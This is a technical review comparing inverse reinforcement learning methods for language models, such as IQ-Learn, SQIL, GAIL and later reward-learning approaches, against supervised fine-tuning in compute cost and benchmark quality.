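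For the demonstration AB, the SFT loss is 0.627 and the squared rewards add up to 1.472. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.774. Adding 5 to both logits following A leaves the policy unchanged but raises the sum of squared rewards to 54.6, which makes the penalty nearly nine times the SFT loss. A developer who suddenly switches from SFT to this loss could therefore spend many updates correcting such offsets. Wulfmeier and colleagues discuss adding a KL penalty or representing the value separately to stabilize this stage, but they found neither necessary.

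The penalty can also leave the best policy unchanged. When each prompt has one demonstrated response, a sufficiently flexible model can give every demonstrated token a logit of 0 and every alternative a very low logit. The demonstrated tokens then have probabilities close to 1 and rewards close to 0, so both terms almost vanish. SFT has the same solution. With such data, any difference between the trained models must come from how the network shares weights across texts, or from stopping training before it fits the data perfectly.

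The two methods have different solutions when a prompt has several demonstrated responses. Suppose that responses are one token long and the expert chooses A 80 per cent of the time. SFT learns to choose A at the same rate. For inverse soft-Q learning with $\lambda = 0.5$, the best logits are 0.15 for A and −0.6 for B, so the policy chooses A 68 per cent of the time. The penalty favours rewards close to zero, which brings the probabilities of A and B closer together.

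Computing the loss requires no rollouts or separate reward model. A training step takes about as many operations per token as in SFT. On continuous control tasks, Garg and colleagues found it helpful to compute the value of the next state with a slowly updated copy of the network. On a language model, such a copy would add a forward pass, or about a third more computation.

### Fixed rewards in SQIL

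Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, had already avoided learning a reward. Their method gives every demonstrated action a reward of 1 and every action in the agent's own rollouts a reward of 0, then runs soft Q-learning. The program repeats two steps:

1. Update $Q$ so that the implied reward is close to 1 on demonstrations and close to 0 on rollouts.
2. Take an action with the current policy and add it to the stored rollouts.

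Since the reward labels never change, the whole procedure is one RL run. The labels start to conflict as the agent improves, because an expert-like action receives 1 in the demonstrations and 0 in the rollouts. By default, Reddy and colleagues draw half of each batch from each source, so the average reward for matching the expert stays at or above 0.5.

Expanding the square shows how the method relates to SFT. On a demonstrated action, the loss is

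$$(r_Q - 1)^2 = r_Q^2 - 2r_Q + 1.$$

The discounted sum of $r_Q$ along a demonstration equals the discounted sum of its log-probabilities plus the value of the starting state. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the log-probabilities, as SFT does, while penalizing large rewards. But it also raises the value of the starting state, and nothing in the demonstrations counteracts this. A model could shift the logits at each position so that every demonstrated token gets a reward of exactly 1, even though the model chooses every token at random.

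SQIL therefore needs rollouts to lower the values of everything outside the demonstrations, which may explain why Garg and colleagues found that SQIL wasn't competitive offline. IQ-Learn works without rollouts because its objective includes the value of the starting state, which rises whenever the logit of any alternative rises. Neither method needs an inner solve, but SQIL on a language model would still sample as slowly as an ordinary RL run.

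### Instability in the online versions

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, traced several of IQ-Learn's failures to its reward penalty. When the program penalizes rewards only on expert data, the best reward for a state-action pair is, up to scale,

$$r = 2\left(1 - \frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_E}\right),$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are how often the policy and the expert visit it. If the policy visits a pair 100 times as often as the expert, the reward is −198. There is no lower limit, so pairs that the expert rarely visits can destabilize training.

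Garg and colleagues' code for continuous control also penalizes rewards on the policy's data. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that this mixed penalty bounds the reward. With the same scale, the pair in the example would have a reward of −1.96. They also prove that the method then amounts to RL with one fixed reward for the expert's data and another for the policy's, much like SQIL. But the mixed penalty changes which policy is optimal, so the usual softmax is no longer exactly right. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct this with an extra network, but this made little difference in their tests.

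$Q$ can also drift. The program compares $Q$ with its own estimate of the next value, so errors can compound. With fixed rewards of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, every true value lies between −100 and 100. Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the estimates to that range and use the upper limit as a fixed target for demonstrated actions. They report that the fixed targets improved performance significantly, though they could justify them only intuitively.

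Drift is worst when demonstrations stop at an arbitrary time limit, because they have no final state to fix the scale. Complete text responses end with a marker that fixes it, but responses cut off at the length limit lack this marker.

IQ-Learn also assigns a value of zero to finished episodes. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, this penalized entering the area too little, and the agent did not reach the goal consistently. Wulfmeier and colleagues kept the zero value in their language-model experiments, where learning the value of finished responses did not improve results.

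Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, found a different weakness in IQ-Learn when they pretrained its policy by behaviour cloning. The randomly initialized rewards quickly made the policy unlearn what it had copied, so any benefit from pretraining was negligible or temporary. A language model avoids the random start when its logits supply both the policy and $Q$. Its $Q$-values may still begin with arbitrary offsets, and the short SFT phase that Wulfmeier and colleagues run first does not remove them.

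Most of these failures involve a policy that changes during training and generates its own data. The offline loss for language models involves no such policy, so it should be more stable, but it can't reveal bad behavior in states missing from the demonstrations.

### Is the reward accurate enough?

Zeng and colleagues object that SQIL and IQ-Learn save computation by sacrificing the accuracy of the reward. Predicting an expert's behaviour under new conditions requires a reward that remains valid under those conditions. IQ-Learn's reward depends on the transitions of the environment where it was learned, and its approximate Q-function doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Zeng and colleagues report that, in robot control tasks with altered environments, the rewards learned by their alternating method gave better results than those learned by existing methods.

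Garg and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on transitions, which prevents simple transfer to new environments. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards for a simulated hopping robot. But a learned reward can correlate closely with the true one in familiar conditions and still fail in new ones.

The objection is weaker for text, where the transitions never change. A program can also compute the value exactly, and the Bellman equation holds by construction because it defines the reward.

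The lack of evidence about other responses is a more serious problem. At a demonstrated prefix, SFT lowers the probability of every token the expert didn't choose. But after a token that no demonstrator wrote, the data contain no example of what should come next. In the two-token example, training on AB never evaluates the logits after B, so the rewards there depend on pretraining and on what the network generalizes from other texts.

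Reddy and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour cloning, saying that it doesn't in general yield a valid soft Q-function. Strictly, Garg and colleagues' one-to-one result means that every Q-function is valid for some reward, but in practice that reward may be arbitrary where there are no data. Wulfmeier and colleagues' online version also applies the squared penalty to additional samples. They found that some rollouts were important for the rewards to track quality consistently across tasks, so making the reward more reliable reintroduces some of the sampling.

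Watson and colleagues defend a reward that depends on its environment as a reasonable compromise. They point out that, in the entropy-regularized setting, identifying the true reward requires demonstrations from two environments or with two discount factors, which a developer teaching one robot one task rarely has. If the aim is to imitate the expert under the same conditions, any reward whose optimal policy matches the expert's is enough.

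A policy can match the expert in training conditions and still fail when disturbed. In one test, Watson and colleagues trained agents on a grid with one goal and one forbidden state, then added a wind that pushed them off course. Without wind, IQ-Learn matched the expert and maximum-entropy IRL fell slightly short. With wind, IQ-Learn scored 0.002, the same as behaviour cloning, while maximum-entropy IRL scored 0.036, GAIL 0.043 and the expert 0.052. The test used a tiny problem and came from developers of a rival method.

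### The cost of using the reward

Offline soft-Q learning moves most of the computation from learning the reward to training a policy on it. In the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter model, learning $Q$ would take about as many operations as the SFT run. Training a new policy on the extracted reward would take the same number as one inner solve, which is more than 99 per cent of the total. If the reward is equally good, the total is still about half that of 500 alternating updates.

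A developer who only wants to imitate the expert can skip the RL run, since the softmax of the logits is already the policy. Optimizing the reward with the same entropy bonus and discount would return the same policy. RL can produce a different policy if the developer changes the objective, the starting model or the prompts.

The usual KL-regularized objective illustrates this. Suppose that the reference model is the trained model itself and $\gamma = 1$. The extracted reward is the response's log-probability plus a constant, so the optimal policy is proportional to

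$$\pi_Q(y|x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

In the two-token example, the trained model produces AB 53 per cent of the time. After RL with $\beta = 1$, it would produce AB 79 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, almost always. RL makes the model's most likely responses even more likely. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar, though not identical, effect without training.

On a robot, the later RL run helps more, because the agent can learn to return to familiar states after a mistake. Watson and colleagues build their method around these two stages. They clone the expert, define the reward as the log-ratio between the cloned policy and a uniform one, and then run RL with a smaller entropy bonus. The cloned policy is already optimal for that reward under the original bonus, so RL can improve on it only if the bonus is smaller. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models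 with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the approach to finetuning much larger control policies.

RL also uses the reward on inputs the demonstrations don't cover. Watson and colleagues designed networks whose policies become nearly uniform far from the data, so that the reward there is close to zero. Ordinary networks don't guarantee this. Even with the special networks, it could help to keep updating the reward during RL so that the policy doesn't exploit its errors, but this again means alternating between reward and policy updates.

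Discounting can also bias the reward toward long responses. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the RL run adds up token rewards without discounting them, each position after the prompt contributes an extra $(1-\gamma)V(s)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values around 5, a response of 1,000 tokens gains about 50 units of reward from its length alone. Using the same discount in both stages removes this bonus, but the policy can still find undemonstrated responses whose rewards are too high. Correcting those rewards takes rollouts and further reward updates, then more policy training.

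## What did a side-by-side test on language models measure?

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same language models with SFT, GAIL and IQ-Learn and timed each method's updates. An offline IQ-Learn update took 4 to 44 per cent longer than an SFT update, and a GAIL update, including sampling, took three to six times as long. Offline IQ-Learn also scored at least as well as SFT on most tests. But the evidence that IQ-Learn's rewards track response quality comes from the online version, which requires sampling.

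### Models and tasks

Wulfmeier and colleagues published the study in September 2024, when the models it used were already becoming outdated. They used three sizes of T5 (2019), from 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and Gecko, the smallest PaLM 2 model (2023).

The test used four tasks: summarizing news articles in one sentence (XSUM), writing short summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and translating English to German (WMT22, which has 285 million examples). The team trained T5 on XSUM and GSM8K with all three methods. On PaLM 2, they compared SFT with IQ-Learn, using TLDR, GSM8K and WMT22. The main PaLM 2 results are for offline IQ-Learn, but some WMT22 runs also used rollouts.

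All four tasks call for short responses, which favours the methods that sample. Sampling would take a larger share of the time with the long responses that current reasoning models produce.

### Time per update

The table gives the measured times in milliseconds, followed by the ratios calculated from them. The sampling row shows the time needed to generate one batch's worth of responses.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
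|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |
| Offline IQ-Learn, relative to SFT | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| Online IQ-Learn with sampling, relative to SFT | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| GAIL with sampling, relative to SFT | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Sampling a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, but sampling a batch took 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as an SFT update. If the sampled responses were about as long as the demonstrations, sampling performed 10 to 19 per cent as many operations per second as training, compared with the 10 per cent assumed in the earlier worked example.

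The GAIL figures fit the operation counts less well. GAIL updates a policy, a discriminator and a value model, which all start as copies of the pretrained model. Its update should therefore take at least three times as long as SFT's, but it took only 1.4 to 2.5 times as long. The timings must also depend on how efficiently each program used its hardware.

Wulfmeier and colleagues warn that the times vary with hardware, implementation and code optimization. They also say the SFT batches were smaller because they added rollouts to the IRL batches. However, they list the same batch sizes for SFT and IQ-Learn: 32 responses for the two smaller models and 16 for T5-XL. If the timed batches did differ, the overhead of offline IQ-Learn is smaller than the table implies. The ratios neither rise nor fall steadily with model size, so they are a poor basis for predicting the overhead on a much larger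 model.

Total training time also depends on how many updates a method needs to reach a given quality. To match SFT's total time on T5-XL, offline IQ-Learn would have to reach the same quality in 24 per cent fewer updates, and GAIL in 68 per cent fewer. GAIL also started from a model trained with SFT, and IQ-Learn began with a short SFT phase. The T5 experiments took between three days and two weeks on Google's own processors, but the paper doesn't give times for each method.

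*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives times for whole runs, though for a different method and on the newer Qwen3-4B-Base model. SFT took 4.5 hours. Self-play fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the demonstrations over its own responses, took about 7.9 hours including sampling, or 1.75 times as long. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests was 2.4 points higher than SFT's.

In their GAIL runs, Wulfmeier and colleagues updated the discriminator after every policy step. They did not time a fully nested method. At T5-XL's speed, 10,000 rounds of one policy step and one discriminator update would take about nine hours. With 500 policy steps before each discriminator update, 10,000 updates would take roughly six months.

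### Quality and diversity

On T5, the IRL methods brought small gains over SFT, with the clearest improvement on GSM8K. In the experiments that varied the amount of training data, T5-base solved only about 6 to 13 per cent of the GSM8K problems, even with a calculator. The gains persisted across dataset sizes and tended to be larger with less data or longer responses. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, SFT models overfitted and got worse as training continued, while IQ-Learn models did not.

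The pattern was similar for PaLM 2 on all three of its tasks. IQ-Learn scored higher than SFT at low sampling temperatures, where both methods did best. On some tasks, SFT was sometimes better at lower levels of accuracy.

The most detailed results are for translation, which Wulfmeier and colleagues scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. SFT scored 32.34 on the test set. IQ-Learn scored between 33.69 and 35.68, depending on $\lambda$, the weight of its penalty on implied rewards. In the text of the paper, they report a gain of up to 2.16 points, but the highest score is 3.34 points above SFT. Picking the highest test score exaggerates the benefit, though. With the $\lambda$ that did best on the separate validation data, IQ-Learn scored 34.63 on the test set, a gain of 2.29 points.

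IQ-Learn may also save some computation after training, because Wulfmeier and colleagues found that it relied less on beam search than SFT did. Translation systems often use beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at each step. Keeping four candidates takes about four times as many operations as generating one translation.

The researchers measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which compares a model's responses with one another, so a lower score means more variety. Adding an entropy bonus to the SFT loss can make a model's text more varied, so they trained SFT models with this bonus as a further baseline. The bonus sharply reduced SFT's accuracy on GSM8K, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the larger SFT models on XSUM. IQ-Learn kept more variety at a given level of performance. Variety could help later RLHF by providing different responses for people to compare and for RL to explore,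 but the researchers did not test this.

### Keeping GAIL stable

GAIL was harder to tune than IQ-Learn. It started from an SFT checkpoint and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the initial model. This was enough on GSM8K, but on XSUM, GAIL also needed the SFT loss added to its own loss to get good results. Without the SFT loss, the T5-large model often kept writing until it reached the length limit, and its summaries scored worse.

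The cause is the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in control tasks. Wulfmeier and colleagues used rewards that were always positive, so a language model can collect more reward by not producing the end marker. The added SFT loss counteracts the bias by raising the probability of complete demonstrated responses, including their end markers. It also keeps the rollouts close enough to the demonstrations for the discriminator's scores to be informative.

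A later test on images also found that adversarial training benefits from an SFT start. In *FAIL* (2026), adversarial training from the original image generator lowered a prompt-following score from 63.38 to 55.23, whereas starting from an SFT checkpoint raised it. Rollouts and policy updates took most of the running time, and the discriminator took little.

Both remedies require complete demonstrations, which for a reasoning model include the expert's reasoning as well as the final answer. TextGAIL also trains its generator on demonstrations, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) cites this requirement as an obstacle to applying it to modern reasoning models.

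### What rollouts added

Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared offline IQ-Learn with an online version, which applies the reward penalty to a mixture of demonstrations and rollouts. On GSM8K with T5-base, rollouts barely improved accuracy but made the responses considerably more varied. With PaLM 2, rollouts did not improve translation scores. The table's IQ-Learn column uses the $\lambda$ that did best on validation data for each mixture.

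| Weight of rollouts in the mixture | Test BLEU with $\lambda = 0$ | Test BLEU with IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.34 | 34.63 |
| 0.1 | 32.77 | 34.50 |
| 0.2 | 32.31 | 34.54 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the method is SFT, so the rollouts should make no difference. The spread of 0.46 points in that column therefore roughly measures the variation between runs. IQ-Learn's gain over SFT is about five times that spread, while the differences between its offline and online scores are well within it.

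The team's explanation is that a language model cannot take back a token. They illustrated this with a small artificial world in which an agent has to move along a row of states to a goal. One time in ten, the agent takes a different action from the one it chose, which can knock it off the row. The demonstrations contain no such mistakes. In one version of the world, the agent can return to the row, and online IQ-Learn succeeded over 11 per cent more often than offline IQ-Learn because the agent learned from its rollouts how to get back. In the other version, the agent cannot return, so it has no recovery to learn. The difference between the two methods was much smaller there and could have been due to chance.

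The comparison with text is imperfect because a model that has written a wrong sum can't delete it but can correct it and continue. Long chains of reasoning leave much more room for such corrections than short summaries and translations do.

Rollouts may also help for a reason unrelated to recovery. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies an advantage of online training when the model being trained cannot reproduce the expert's policy exactly. A model too small to copy everything will make some errors, and training on its own responses changes which ones it makes. But the online methods in that analysis have access to the expert's probabilities for text the model has written. Those probabilities are available when the expert is another language model, but not when the only data are demonstrations.

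The usual argument for rollouts is that without them, small errors build up over a long response. Zeng and colleagues cite recent work in which SFT's guarantees and practical performance do not get worse on longer problems. The guarantees assume that training finds the exact minimum of the SFT loss, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

### Do the rewards track quality?

Rollouts mattered more for the rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues sampled responses for the whole validation set of each task, added up the implied rewards of the tokens in each response, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the task's usual scores. Rank correlation is 1 if both put the responses in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. ROUGE and ChrF, like BLEU, measure overlap with a reference text.

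| Task and score | Online IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| GSM8K, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K, accuracy without a calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

All the IQ-Learn figures come from the online version, with a rollout weight of 0.1. The team found that online data was important for consistent correlations across the tasks, particularly because the test used the model's own responses. On translation, the correlation also rose with $\lambda$.

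On GSM8K the correlation is too weak for the reward to be much use in choosing between responses. The team suggests this is because accuracy depends only on the final expression, while the reward adds up every token before it.

The SFT column is a poor baseline. With an undiscounted reward, a response's total reward is its log-probability plus the value of its prompt, and SFT leaves that value arbitrary. Suppose one response has a log-probability of −20 and a prompt value of 10, while a response to a different prompt has a log-probability of −30 and a prompt value of 40. Their total rewards are −10 and 10, so the less probable response gets the higher reward because of its prompt. Arbitrary prompt values could therefore produce correlations near zero even if the SFT model had learned something about quality. IQ-Learn's penalty discourages such arbitrary values.

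Pooling responses to different prompts could also make IQ-Learn look better than it is. Some posts are easier to summarize than others, and a reward that was higher for easy posts would correlate with ROUGE even if it could not tell good summaries of a post from bad ones. RL needs a reward that can tell them apart, because the policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Training a new policy on the learned rewards would have been a more direct test, but the team did not do this.

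*Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about rewards learned without rollouts. It proves that SFT on text is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective without discounting, and it recovers a reward for each token from an ordinary SFT model. It also proves that, near the optimum, the reward is accurate if the model produces each text about as often as the expert does. This gives little assurance that the reward is accurate for unfamiliar responses, which a later RL run would explore.

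So far, the evidence about rewards comes from the online version of IQ-Learn, not the faster offline version. Offline training took 1.04 to 1.44 times as long per update as SFT. Online training took 3.1 to 4.6 times as long when every update used a full batch of new rollouts, but sampling less often and reusing old rollouts could reduce that time.

### A language model with a backspace

Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, had already combined IQ-Learn with reused rollouts. They also added a backspace token that lets the model undo a mistake by deleting the previous token. Since ordinary text contains no backspaces, they inserted random wrong tokens into some demonstrations, each followed by a backspace. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, more than twice the size of T5-XL. To fit it on four small graphics processors, they stored its weights at 4-bit precision and trained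 only a small set of added weights.

With texts of 1,024 tokens, sampling one batch took as long as 33 SFT steps. Sampling at every step would have made the average step about 37 times as long as an SFT step. Cundy and Ermon reduced this to 5.4 times by sampling only once every 16 steps and using each stored text about eight times. More than half of the remaining time went on the gradient step, which took 3.5 times as long as in SFT because it had to process rollouts as well as demonstrations, and because the deleted tokens prevented the use of some fast routines for processing text. Moving the sampling to separate processors, as Cundy and Ermon suggest, would not remove the extra time spent on the gradient step.

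On arithmetic problems, where the responses are short, sampling added almost no time. The average step took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as SFT's. The figure is a range because the published table gives two different times for an SFT step.

The results support the idea that rollouts help more when a model can undo its mistakes. On arithmetic, SequenceMatch was only slightly better than SFT when the demonstrations contained no backspaces, and its advantage was larger when they did. On web text, it scored 0.91 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.85 for SFT. SFT with the backspace token but without the new loss scored 0.84, so the token alone did not produce the gain. But a simpler method that penalizes repetition scored 0.89. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.02, so SequenceMatch may be no better than the simpler method.

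## What have later runs that learn rewards from demonstrations cost?

Since 2024, researchers have learned rewards from demonstrations for language models of up to 8 billion parameters, usually with no more policy training than one or a few ordinary RL runs. In one direct timing, learning the reward made an RL run take 48 per cent longer. That increase is probably acceptable to a developer who would run RL anyway, but one who would otherwise stop after SFT has to add the whole RL run, and it is hard to get better results than SFT alone gives.

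### A few long rounds

Li and colleagues limited the sampling by working in a few long rounds. They estimate that reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), their method with a separate reward model, takes as long as two SFT runs plus the time to generate a response to every prompt. They estimate that IRFT, their single-model version, takes as long as one SFT run plus generation.

The estimate for IRFT looks low. Each update trains on a demonstration and a rollout, and needs the reference model's probability for both. For a model with $N$ parameters and texts of equal length, the update takes $16N$ operations per demonstration token, and generating the rollout adds $2N$. SFT takes $6N$, so IRFT needs about three times as many operations, or slightly fewer if it reuses its rollouts.

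IRFT includes an existing method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), as a special case. SPIN, which Chen and colleagues derived from a two-player game in 2024, trains a model to favour the demonstrations over responses from its own earlier version. The two algorithms are the same if IRFT samples only once, before training starts, so SPIN is a form of IRL.

The link also makes IRFT's results less impressive. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, IRFT's best score was only 0.01 points higher than the score of the two-round run, which is the same as SPIN's second iteration. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 37.27 for SFT, 37.35 for SPIN's first iteration and 37.69 for the best version of IRFT.

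Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, came closest to the classical nested loop. Each of their rounds has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and pair each one with a demonstration.
2. Fit a reward model that scores the demonstrations above the policy's responses.
3. Run a policy optimization such as PPO against that reward.

Each round takes about as much compute as an RLHF run but needs no human labelling. A round optimizes the policy once for all the gradient steps used to fit the reward model, whereas the classical loop optimizes it for every step. Zeng, Liu and colleagues also limit the number of steps in that optimization.

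The test of the method used 10,000 demonstrations, which were summaries of Reddit posts written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After SFT on these, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the larger one in 24 per cent of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. After the IRL rounds, it won 33 per cent. The larger model had been trained by RLHF with human comparisons, so the demonstrations already reflected the kind of data that the method is meant to do without.

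For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on general conversations, they replaced PPO with an online version of DPO, which needs less memory, and ran two rounds. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.03 after SFT to 61.73 after the first round and 62.76 after the second. Almost two thirds of the total gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then 6.60. The second round added less than the first on both measures, though it probably took about as much compute.

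SPIN's MT-Bench score in the same test fell to 3.29 after two iterations, well below the SFT model's. Zeng, Liu and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to keeping the reward and the policy in separate networks. But Li and colleagues got good results from two iterations of SPIN on a similar model, so tuning may have contributed as much to the drop.

### Alternating within a single run

Other methods update the reward while one RL run is under way. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the adversarial approach of GAIL and AIRL to reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier $D$ to estimate the probability that a token belongs to a good solution, and turns it into a reward:

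$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D).$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 2.2, one with 0.5 gets 0, and one with 0.1 gets -2.2. The policy's reward is the average over the response, so extra length alone doesn't increase it.

R-AIRL first trains the classifier alone for 250 steps. It then makes three classifier updates for each GRPO update of the policy and repeats this 400 times, for a total of 1,450 classifier updates and 400 policy updates. The convergence proof for alternating methods requires the opposite, with the policy adapting faster than the reward. Fanconi and colleagues update the classifier more often because a classifier that falls behind the policy gives noisy rewards that the policy can exploit.

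On GSM8K, R-AIRL beat SFT by about 14 to 16 percentage points with all three models tested. It also scored higher in four of the six tests on medical and general science questions, but by less than 3 points each time, with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

Wu and colleagues' rePIRL method updates the reward and the policy once per batch of problems. They trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter models on 7,000 mathematics problems and then on 7,000 coding problems, using four Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions to each problem as demonstrations. With 128 problems per batch and two passes through the data, the mathematics stage has about 110 batches. The reward's learning rate is about a seventeenth of the policy's, so the reward probably changes slowly, as it should according to the theory.

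The main rePIRL runs use an automatic answer checker as well as demonstrations. The checker rewards the policy for correct answers and sorts the rollouts used to train the reward model. Correct rollouts join the demonstrations as good examples, and only incorrect ones count as bad examples. Wu and colleagues introduced this sorting after early versions proved unstable.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a much smaller reward model. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the length, and the shares of five topics. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products estimates the probability that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The model has only 45 parameters, so refitting it takes negligible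 computation, and its coefficients show which properties raise the reward.

For the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. PARED fitted a separate reward for each audience and trained one 3-billion-parameter policy to serve both. During training, PARED refitted the rewards on the policy's recent responses.

Wiliński and colleagues also describe two related systems. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) introduced RARO, which trains a policy and a critic together on pairs of expert and policy answers, without an answer checker. VARL, by Damani and colleagues (2026), combines a discriminator with a checker's reward to preserve properties of the demonstrations and make the checker harder to exploit.

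The table summarizes the runs. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Method | Model size | Reward and policy updates | Hardware and time | Result against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, Li and colleagues | 1.4B, with a 1B reward model | one round | – | higher scores from an independent reward model |
| IRFT, Li and colleagues | 7B | ten rounds in the best run | – | 61.03 against 59.48 on benchmarks |
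| IRL with PPO, Zeng, Liu and colleagues | 1B | one policy optimization per round | – | 33% against 24% wins over a 6.9B model |
| IRL with online DPO, Zeng, Liu and colleagues | 7B | two rounds | – | 62.76 against 60.03 on benchmarks |
| R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues | 4B to 8B | three reward updates per policy update, 400 times | 4 A100-class processors | higher in seven of nine tests |
| rePIRL, Wu and colleagues | 3B and 4B | one of each per batch, about 110 batches | 8 RTX PRO 6000 processors, 13.3 hours for 3B on mathematics | 33.5 against 20.6 on mathematics with 3B, helped by a checker |
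| PARED, Wiliński and colleagues | 3B and 4B | reward refitted during the RL run | – | 72.1% against 79.0% wins over the starting model with 3B; 85.8% when run after SFT |

All these methods start from a pretrained model, and most start from one that already follows instructions. None trains a new policy for every gradient step on the reward. All except IRFT improve the policy with algorithms designed for fixed rewards, such as GRPO and PPO. IRFT trains its one model directly on pairs of responses.

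The saving is large. An ordinary RL run on rePIRL's mathematics problems took 9 hours, so a separate run for each of the 110 batches would have taken about 41 days on the same processors.

### What the reward adds to an RL run

That 9-hour run used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The run needed no reward model because the answer checker supplied the reward. rePIRL also uses RLOO and took 13.3 hours with the same 3-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues say this is about 1.4 times as long, but their reported hours give a ratio of 1.48. Learning the reward added 4.3 hours on eight processors, or 34 processor-hours. PRIME, a method that learns a reward from the checker's verdicts without demonstrations, took 14.6 hours.

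A rough count of operations helps explain the figure. It assumes that the reward model is as large as the policy, that demonstrations and rollouts are equal in number and length, and that sampling performs a tenth as many operations per second as the other phases. One unit of time is how long $N$ operations per token take outside sampling.

| Phase | Operations per rollout token | Units of time |
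|---|---|---|
| Sample rollouts | $2N$ | 20 |
| Update the policy | $6N$ | 6 |
| Train the reward model on rollouts | $6N$ | 6 |
| Train the reward model on demonstrations | $6N$ | 6 |
| Score the rollouts with the new reward | $2N$ | 2 |

The first two phases make up the ordinary RL run, with $8N$ operations and 26 units of time. The other three add $14N$ operations, which nearly triples the total, but only 14 units of time, an increase of 54 per cent, close to the measured 48 per cent. Time increases by less because the reward model only processes existing text, while the slow sampling is already part of the ordinary run. If sampling ran at a twentieth of the speed of the other phases, the extra time would be only 30 per cent.

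R-AIRL's schedule probably adds more. If each classifier update reads as much text as one batch of rollouts, three updates and a scoring pass add 20 units of time to the 28 that a GRPO step with a reference model takes, making each step 71 per cent longer. The 250 warm-up steps also sample responses, which would bring the total to about 2.3 times the length of an ordinary run. Fanconi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights at low precision, so the actual ratio may differ.

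PARED shows that a small reward model can still take a lot of computation to use. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a separate 27-billion-parameter model. Reading a response with that model takes 54 billion operations per token, compared with a total of about 30 billion for sampling the response, running the reference model and fully updating the 3-billion-parameter policy. A developer who used the two scores directly as a reward would also need the large model, so learning from demonstrations adds almost no computation compared with that kind of RL run.

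None of these totals includes training another policy on the finished reward. Wu and colleagues froze their reward and used it to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on a different set of mathematics problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained with the answer checker, but training it took another RL run.

### Does cost explain why IRL is uncommon?

When Li and colleagues introduced their methods in 2024, they noted that developers typically fit reward models to comparisons rather than demonstrations. The 2026 alignment tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues still describes the standard procedure as SFT on demonstrations followed by RL on a reward learned from comparisons.

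The computation required explains part of this. In the earlier example with a 7-billion-parameter model, an RL run took about 270 times as many operations as an SFT run, so a small team with only demonstrations has good reason to stop after SFT. Computation explains less for developers who already run RL, because a learned reward might increase their training time by half, or double it with a heavier schedule. They more likely avoid IRL because of how well the alternatives work.

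SFT is the most obvious alternative to learning a reward. In PARED's main test, the SFT model beat the starting model in 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, PARED without SFT in 72.1 per cent, and PARED after SFT in 85.8 per cent. In this test, IRL was therefore more useful as an addition to SFT than as a replacement. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone won 64.6 per cent, SFT alone 57.9 per cent, and the two together 65.5 per cent. A learned reward may therefore be most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

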